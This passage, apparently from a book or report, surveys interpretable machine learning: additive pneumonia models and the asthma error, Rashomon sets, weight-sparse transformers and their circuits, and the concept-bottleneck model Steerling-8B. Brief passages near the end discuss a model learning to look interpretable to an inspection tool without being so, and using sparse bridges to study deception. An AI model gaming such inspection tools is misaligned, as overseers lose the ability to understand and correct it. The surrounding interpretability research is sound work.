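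This kind of explanation covers the disease, not the statistical program that found the correlation. Similarly, if Cyc found reasons for a language model's answer after the model gave it, those reasons might show that the answer was correct but not how the model reached it. A doctor may only need to know that the answer is correct.

Yang proposes putting the readable part on the path from input to output instead. In his example of a system that handles refund requests, a neural network does the flexible work, but the refund amount appears as a named value that the company can inspect and change before the system acts on it. The company can therefore stop a bad refund, but it can't see how the network arrived at the amount.

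Yang's paper proposes a design but reports no performance measurements. He notes that most existing systems of this kind have a small neural component and handle a single task. He also argues that making an entire language model readable would destroy much of its capacity, because it would rule out superposition. That argument depends on the account of neurons that Cammarata disputes.

Yang's design would need a very broad set of written concepts to cover as many subjects as a language model does. He takes Cyc as evidence that experts can't build such a set from scratch, and suggests using machine learning to merge and extend the symbolic systems that already exist in different fields. This could save much of the labour that Cyc required, but people would no longer have written or checked every rule.

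## A pneumonia model that doctors could read

Cyc's builders got readable parts by writing rules by hand. Programmers can get them with less work by letting a program learn from data while restricting the form of what it can learn. In one medical case, this restriction reduced accuracy very little and exposed an error that could have killed patients.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

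The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, scored 0.77. On a second dataset, the network led by about 0.02.

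Another method in the project learned if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without treatment, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, so a hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

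The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned this rule too, since the pattern was in the data, but nobody found the rule inside the network. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored better.

Once the researchers suspected the asthma pattern, they could have repaired the network, for example by removing the asthma input and retraining. They were more worried about errors that nobody had thought of. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that the researchers could set to zero or make positive. Its AUC was about 0.02 lower than the network's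 on one dataset and 0.09 lower on the other.

### One curve per input

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a more flexible kind of readable model. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died, and describe each patient with 46 inputs such as age, temperature and blood pressure. A generalized additive model predicts a patient's chance of death, *p*, from a sum of curves:

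log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ⱼ is one input, *f*ⱼ is the curve that training finds for it, and β₀ is a baseline. The left side is a risk score, which the model converts into a probability. The curves can take any shape, unlike in logistic regression, where every *f*ⱼ is a straight line.

In a plain sum, an input contributes the same amount whatever the other inputs are. This is sometimes wrong. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The researchers therefore added a few terms for pairs of inputs:

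log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Anyone can plot a pair term as a heat map. The training procedure kept the ten most useful of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of a baseline and 56 plots.

Each prediction starts from a baseline score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and everything else adds nothing, the score is −0.85, or a 30% chance of death.

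The researchers compared this model with random forests, which average many decision trees, and with LogitBoost, a boosting method that adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They tested the models on the pneumonia task and a much larger one, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
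| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate of the five on the pneumonia data and trailed boosting by 0.0002 on the readmission data. Caruana and colleagues did not include a neural network in this comparison. If the old network beat logistic regression by 0.02 on the pneumonia data, it scored about 0.86 and may have been slightly better than the additive model.

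### Editing the asthma term

The new model learned the asthma pattern again, but now it was visible in one of the 56 plots. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk can delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If asthma subtracted 0.3 from the score, the 86-year-old with a fever would have a predicted risk of 24% instead of 30%. Deleting the term would bring the risk back to about 30% without changing the other curves.

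Removing the asthma input and retraining would be less reliable, because the curves for related inputs, such as wheezing, could shift to capture part of asthma's effect. Redrawing the term requires medical knowledge, because the hospitals had treated most patients with asthma intensively and the data contain little evidence of what happens without that treatment.

The other plots showed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either effect. These findings are better evidence for the value of readability than the asthma term, which the researchers already knew to look for. An odd flat stretch in the heart rate plot led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently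 entered every normal rate as 0.

However, the researchers found these problems themselves, and they report no experiment on how many such errors practising doctors would catch. At a minute per plot, a doctor could read the pneumonia model in about an hour, but the readmission model, which has 4,456 terms, would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead rank the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 are relevant. This explains individual predictions well, but a harmful term that affects few patients could go unnoticed for a long time.

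### Many models that are almost equally good

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks results like these are common. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She was mainly talking about structured data whose inputs already have clear meanings.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but according to Rudin, a learned model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. COMPAS also illustrates the fidelity gap between a model and an imitation of it. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model that imitated its scores, found that their imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated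 with age and criminal history in such data, so COMPAS may have produced its scores without using race directly.

Her argument for expecting accurate simple models relies on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

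*R* = {*f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + θ},

where *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is the loss of model *f* on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin that the programmer chooses. If the lowest loss is 0.200 and θ is 0.005, the set contains every model with a loss of at most 0.205.

When this set is large, it probably contains a simple model, but this isn't guaranteed. Semenova and colleagues can prove that one exists only under further assumptions, roughly that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones. Finding the best simple model can be a very hard computation, so they suggest that a programmer first run several standard methods, which is easier. If the methods all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and the search is worth the effort. The pneumonia data pass this test, since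 all five methods scored within 0.015 of each other.

In AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Data on loans, crime and health are often too noisy to support a complicated model. She and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

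She also describes a case in which readability improved accuracy. When she was predicting failures in New York's power grid, her first, opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. She switched to simple models, which let the engineers point out mistakes in the models and the data. The corrected models were more accurate than the opaque ones. A benchmark can't measure this advantage if nobody can correct its data.

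A large Rashomon set also makes any single readable model less informative, because two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs. This resembles the freedom to rotate a recommender's factors, except that rotation leaves every prediction unchanged, while two models in a Rashomon set can disagree about a particular patient. Rudin proposes examining the whole set to find which inputs matter in every model.

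Rudin told AIhub that opaque models are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when a program outlines organs in a medical scan. She also said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable". In her view, nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for them.

### How additive models compare now

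The 2015 results are old, and models for tabular data (data in rows and columns) have improved a great deal. The usual additive model in current comparisons is the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, which comes from some of the same researchers. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continually updated comparison on 51 datasets. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten times for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard with 99 entries:

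| Model | Type | Elo | Expected share of wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 71% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 70% |
| EBM | Additive, with pairs | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 18% |

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that has already trained on many other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. Kumo-Tabular, the leader, beats the EBM almost every time. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the leaderboard also compares each model with the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method improves on the EBM by 21%, on LightGBM by 17% and on Kumo-Tabular by 4%. The additive model is therefore still close to boosted trees, as it was in 2015, but the best opaque models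 are now well ahead of both. The EBM's Elo score is for a combination of several versions, which is harder to read than one. A tuned EBM scored 1,220 without combining versions.

The gap may be smaller in medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared one foundation model, TabPFN v2.5, with twelve older methods on twelve clinical tasks. The best older method won on ten of the tasks, and most differences in AUC were within 0.02. This fits Rudin's point about noisy data. However, the comparison included no additive model with curves, and newer foundation models are stronger than TabPFN v2.5. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed results from 430 datasets and found that neither of the two kinds of model was consistently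 better, although neural networks tended to do better with more data and inputs.

Additive models may have an advantage when new cases differ from the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) trained models on datasets with a region removed, then tested them on that region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. On 300 ordinary datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. But it uses every pair of inputs, which for the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 heat maps instead of ten.

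Even ten heat maps can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the pair terms of models such as the EBM are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. He restricts each term to a bell-shaped bump. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as an additive model without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them. How much accuracy is lost by making a model readable therefore depends partly on how strictly one defines readability.

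### Inputs that already have names

The pneumonia model is readable largely because people had done much of the interpretation before training began. Its inputs include findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. Someone had already read each X-ray and recorded these findings, so the model did not have to process the images.

If the inputs were the pixels of the X-ray, an additive model would have one curve for the brightness of each pixel. The curves would be easy to plot but would mean nothing to a doctor, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in another. The model would also be inaccurate, since recognising a shape depends on combinations of many pixels. Text raises the same difficulty, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she believes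 some forms of it are possible there without losing accuracy. Some builders of language models try to give the model parts that people can name by training a layer of human concepts into it.

### What a curve says about causes

It is easy to mistake a readable curve for a medical finding. The asthma plot accurately showed what the model had learned, but using it to guide treatment would have seriously harmed patients. Doctors caught the mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, but they may not know enough to catch mistakes in other curves.

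The curve for age, for example, rises slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first rise might reflect retirement, which could change people's activity or health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be noise, since the estimates are less certain at that age. The model predicts equally well whichever explanation is right. To choose between them, researchers would need to study other patients or find out how hospitals treated the patients in this data.

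## A language model with most of its connections removed

Additive models are readable because their form keeps most inputs from interacting. In 2018 AI alignment researchers debated on an online forum whether programmers could make neural networks similarly readable. The proposal was to turn a trained network into pseudocode, a rough outline of its algorithm, in pieces small enough for a person to understand within an hour using pen and paper. One critic predicted that training a human-level AI for capability alone would produce "spaghetti code", with too many interacting modules for any team to understand. The critic also argued that training for understandability as well would make the learning problem much harder, perhaps impossible. The critic had once rewritten someone else's compression code after failing to find a bug in it, and the readable version ran significantly slower.

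The proposer hoped that limiting some fairly simple quantity during training would make networks understandable as a side effect. In November 2025, an OpenAI team led by Leo Gao tested limiting one such quantity, the number of connections, by training small language models in which nearly every weight is zero (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

### How training removes connections

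A weight of zero has the same effect as no connection. The models resemble OpenAI's older GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Each training step adjusts the weights as usual, then sets all but the largest in magnitude in each matrix to zero. A removed connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough. Training starts with all the connections, and the number kept usually falls over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a model with 400 million weights would keep about 400,000.

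Under this limit, spreading a concept over many places uses up scarce weights. If ten neurons use a concept that the model stores across ten numbers, their connections take up 100 of the few available weights. Storing the concept in a single number would take only ten. In an ordinary network, each neuron is connected to all ten numbers anyway. Training a sparse network should therefore lead to less superposition and simpler roles for each neuron.

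The team left one part of the model dense, a table of how likely each piece of text is to follow the one before it. The vocabulary has 2,048 pieces, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. These entries are easy to understand, and they cover common pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to store them.

### Finding the smallest circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is a neuron or another single number inside the model. Switching it off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. A separate round of training leaves the model's weights alone and sets the switches to minimise

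task loss + *c* × (number of nodes left on),

where *c* determines how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. The target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting the connections between its remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, which is evidence that the nodes are necessary for that task.

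### A circuit that closes a quotation

Python code can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The opening mark sets different numbers inside the model depending on whether it is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer read these numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
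3. In layer 10, an attention head looks back over the text. It multiplies a number at the current position, the query, by a number at each earlier position, the key, and copies most from the positions where the product is highest. The key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks, and the query is always positive, so the head copies mostly from the opening mark. What it copies is the output of the other neuron.
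4. A positive result makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative result makes it close with a single one.

Suppose the product is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four later positions. The head divides its attention in proportion to *e* raised to each product, so the opening mark gets *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 4), or about 97%. If the second neuron's output is −1 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, the head copies −0.97 and the model predicts a single mark.

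Working out a circuit like this took about one researcher-day, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand and changing activations to test the descriptions. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its two neurons and two attention channels and the rest of the network, so the explanation doesn't cover everything these parts do. One node in the circuit keeps its meaning across ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as an especially clean example, and others are messier.

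A circuit for closing lists provided a more demanding test because the researchers could use its explanation to predict mistakes. A Python list can contain other lists, so the model sometimes has to close two brackets instead of one. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 100 pieces they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. The complete model did make this mistake, which tests on short lists would not have revealed, and so did dense models of similar ability.

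### What the sparsity costs

Removing more connections from a model of a given size makes its predictions worse and its circuits smaller. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and also shrinks its circuits, because there are more possible connections to choose from and each neuron ends up with fewer nonzero ones. But the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

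Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If computation were the only cost, matching a dense model that costs $1 million to train would take a sparse model that costs $100 million to $1 billion.

Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying whole blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights out of 32,768. The chip can multiply the whole block, including the zeros, or handle the nonzero weights individually in the slower units. The team found the slower units more efficient only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

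A specialised chip would help, but it would need extra space for wiring to route each weight separately. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones. Training also takes extra computation, because the procedure computes an update even for weights that are currently zero to decide which ones to keep. Better training methods could remove some of the waste, for example by preventing neurons from becoming permanently inactive.

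*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists both the size limit and the extra computation as problems. Larger models have been less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, but set at most 90% of the weights to zero. The share of nonzero weights was therefore at least 100 times that in OpenAI's sparsest models.

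The forum critic's prediction was about human-level AI, so these experiments can't refute it. They show that training for capability and readability together is possible on a small scale. The critic's worry about lost performance looks well founded, since Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Because dense models take much less compute, the team also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside bridges, small networks that translate each model's activations into the other's, with one bridge before every attention layer and every neuron layer.

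Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixed runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, when they reproduce the dense model's predictions. A model with four attention layers and four neuron layers allows 2⁸ = 256 ways to split a run between the two models, but the team trained only on runs that cross once.

The researchers tested the bridges by editing the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. In the first test, the code contained a double-quoted string, and they shifted the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model towards its value for a single mark. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In the second test, the code contained a line ending in "True", which needs a colon if it starts with "while" but not if it starts with "return". Shifting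 the relevant number made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These results suggest that some of the sparse model's concepts correspond to something the dense model uses, but they don't show that the dense model works through the same steps. The researchers call the results preliminary because they chose both numbers by hand and the dense model had only four layers.

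### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit can perform a task even if the model doesn't use that circuit to perform it. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits here too, and these looked readable. But the same method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate, while choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. Switching off most of a model changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, so they can do things they don't do in the complete model.

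Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can succeed by using Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The replication searched for circuits using only such sentences, then tested them on sentences about two people of the same gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong, which suggests that they were relying on it.

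This casts more doubt on the 16-fold difference in circuit size than on the quotation and bracket circuits, which the OpenAI researchers also tested by hand. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but even choosing between "he" and "she" then took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which replacing a supposedly irrelevant activation with one from other text should make no difference.

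The replication blames the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid that search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places, such as text near "called" or "shouted". To test the rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies and calculate

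recovery = 1 − (*L*(rule) − *L*(full)) / (*L*(removed) − *L*(full)),

where *L* is the model's loss. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it according to the rule leaves an increase of 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It also has to work reliably on new text.

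| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand. But only 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have a reliable rule, and even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter do. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

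### Other ways to limit interactions

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may take less compute than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each neuron layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the strongest activations stay active at each position in the text. A language model given only written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 87% accuracy which new passages would activate them, compared with 61% for the neurons of a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Across 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

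The cost is a wider model. This one has eight times as many neurons per layer as the equally accurate dense model. Across 35 models, the researchers found that the loss was roughly proportional to

*M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015),

where *M* measures the width of a layer and *K* is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 therefore takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some existing large models already increase their effective width without a proportional increase in computation. If the pattern continued in larger models, readable neurons could cost far less than weight sparsity does, but a five-layer model of children's stories is weak evidence for that. The circuits also consist only of neurons, so they leave the attention layers unexplained.

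Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, propose changing the hardware. They observe that readable models, such as decision trees and additive models, tend to be localised, meaning that they mix many inputs only when doing so substantially improves predictions. Current AI chips move data so quickly that builders have little reason to limit mixing. If communication were slower, builders would need models with fewer interactions and more capable individual units.

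The argument is mainly an analogy with models for small datasets. In the closest experiment that Seet and colleagues cite, penalising long connections in small neural networks made them more modular and easier to interpret, with only a slight loss of performance. The brain is hard to interpret, although it shows that localised hardware can support intelligence. Seet and colleagues attribute this difficulty mainly to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use in mathematics. More capable artificial units could create the same problem by moving the complexity inside each unit. The researchers also expect companies to adopt localised hardware only if it has other benefits, such as lower energy use.

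### From quotation marks to goals

The tasks in OpenAI's experiment are very simple. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the forum post that announced the paper (leogao, 2025), asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He expected the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles to involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Gao and colleagues largely concede this point. Even under optimistic assumptions, they expect complex behaviours in capable models to have extremely large circuits, which people might need AI help to read. If explaining each circuit took one day, one researcher would need about 40 years to explain 10,000 behaviours. Gao and colleagues also accept that some complex behaviours may have no simple description.

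The announcement, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, sets the goal of a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, so the plan does not depend on making the most capable models sparse. Circuit patterns that recur in such a model might show researchers what to look for in more capable ones. As preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, the paper reports that they tend to predict the same pieces of text poorly. This is weak support, since two models can do poorly on the same text and still process it differently.

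The team also suggests bridging a capable dense model to a sparse one only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusing requests. The forum critic had similarly suggested in 2018 training for understandability only in small modules that matter most for safety. Bridging only those behaviours would save a great deal of computation, but somebody would have to choose the examples of deception to train on, and the sparse model might not explain kinds of deception missing from those examples.

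## Steerling-8B, a language model that works through named concepts

Removing connections simplifies the parts of a network, but someone still has to work out what each part represents. In a concept bottleneck model, the builders choose and name the concepts before training. One part of the model scores the input on each concept, and a second part computes the answer from those scores alone. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues credit Koh and colleagues with formalizing this design in 2020.

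Suppose a hospital wanted to predict pneumonia deaths from X-ray images with a two-part model. The first part might score an image for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the lungs. The second might multiply each score by a weight and add up the results to get a prediction. A doctor who saw no fluid in the image could set that score to zero and get a new prediction.

Training such a model requires examples labeled for every concept, which are expensive to produce. The list of concepts is also never complete, so the model often loses accuracy unless its builders add a side channel that bypasses the concepts.

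Concept scores can also leak, meaning that they carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose a model gives articles about men's sport a "sport" score of 0.90 and articles about women's sport 0.95. The second part can then use the score to distinguish the two, although "gender" isn't on the list. A test that changes the score would not expose the leak, because the answer would still change by the expected amount.

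In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built named concepts into Steerling-8B, a full language model with about 8 billion weights. They work for Guide Labs, which calls itself a "product-focused research company". Guide Labs offers the model through a platform called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readable models can compete with opaque ones.

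### A library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody could label a language model's training text by hand, so the team built an automated system called Atlas:

1. The researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model from the French company Mistral tagged each passage with short phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 that looked incoherent. The Mistral model named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, but about 80 describe tone and eight relate to AI alignment.
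3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages. It then labeled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

This took far less human labour per concept than Cyc did, but people checked only a tiny fraction of the result. The same Mistral model that had written the tags and named the clusters also judged the smaller model's labels, which averaged 2.94 on a scale where 2 means that a concept is weakly present in a passage and 3 means moderately present. In small samples from the earlier steps, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the judge did.

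The team also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words with the highest lift,

*P*(word | concept) / *P*(word).

A word that makes up 1% of the text labeled with a concept but 0.05% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name the concept behind each. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27% and saw mostly noise in 17%.

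In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and the names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less. Atlas evidently names word lists at least as well as people do. But 34 concepts are 0.1% of the library, and Madsen and colleagues say the study doesn't validate every concept. The ratings also don't show whether Steerling-8B uses a concept as its name suggests.

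### How a word gets its score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 blanks, starting with the one it can predict most confidently, rather than writing from left to right. For each blank, the model's layers produce a list of 4,096 activations, *h*. The model then scores every word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of *h* with that word's list of numbers, *W*ᵧ.

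The concept module sits just before this last step. It splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

The first part, *k*, comes from the named concepts. For each one, the module multiplies a learned list of 4,096 numbers by the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. The second part, *u*, works the same way for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The third part, *ε*, is the residual, or whatever is left over. The finished model uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones.

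A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each word's score splits in the same way:

score of *y* = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ.

Here is a split with invented numbers for the sentence "The tennis player shouted at the ___":

| Source | Activation | Added to "umpire" | Added to "judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: tennis | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Named concept: legal disputes | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
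| An unnamed concept | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Residual | – | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 3.0 |

The model converts scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score, so "umpire" is *e*^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as "judge". Without the tennis concept, "umpire" would score 1.9 and "judge" 2.1, making "judge" slightly more likely. The unnamed concept adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two words.

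The exactness of the split proves little by itself, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to *h* even if the concept activations were random. The finished model also scores words exactly as it would if *h* skipped the module. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* claims that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but it does not do so with the residual in place.

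### Making the activations match the names

The activations get their meaning from training. Besides the usual loss for wrong words, training penalises the model when its named concepts disagree with Atlas's labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the penalty uses the probability that the concept appears at least once,

1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)…,

where *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the blanks in the passage. Activations of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

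Another penalty pushes the unnamed concepts to cover whatever the named ones miss, which shrinks the residual. A third penalty reduces overlap between the unnamed and named concepts. Training also deletes random parts of the residual so that the model can't rely on it too much.

To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's own activations for named concepts with activations based on Atlas's labels, which can't carry anything extra. When the team phased this out completely during a smaller model's main training run, the concepts matched their names much less closely, scoring about 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.7. For Steerling-8B, the team phased it out only over the last 150 billion tokens of training. From then on, nothing prevented the model from adding hidden information to the activations, and none of the team's four readability measures tests directly for leakage.

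In a forum thread titled *Steerling-8B*, one user worried that the model might look interpretable while its named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The user, who ran no tests, compared the approach to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of a tool meant to inspect it. The model may then learn to get good results from the tool without becoming any easier to understand. The named concepts do affect the output, because their contributions are part of the sum that determines each word. But the objection is reasonable if it is about the names, since a concept could match Atlas's labels well and still affect the output in ways its name doesn't describe.

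Outsiders can investigate this because Guide Labs has released the model's weights. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running Steerling-8B on a desktop machine.

### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a word's score comes from concepts with

(|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ|) / (|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ| + |*ε*·*W*ᵧ|).

For "umpire" in the invented example, this share is (3.8 + 1.0) / 5.5, or 87%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6%, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%.

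The 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts. If the named concepts had added 1.0 to "umpire" and the unnamed ones 3.8, the measure would still be 87%. Madsen and colleagues give no figure for the named concepts alone, so the share of a typical prediction that people can read in Atlas's terms is unknown.

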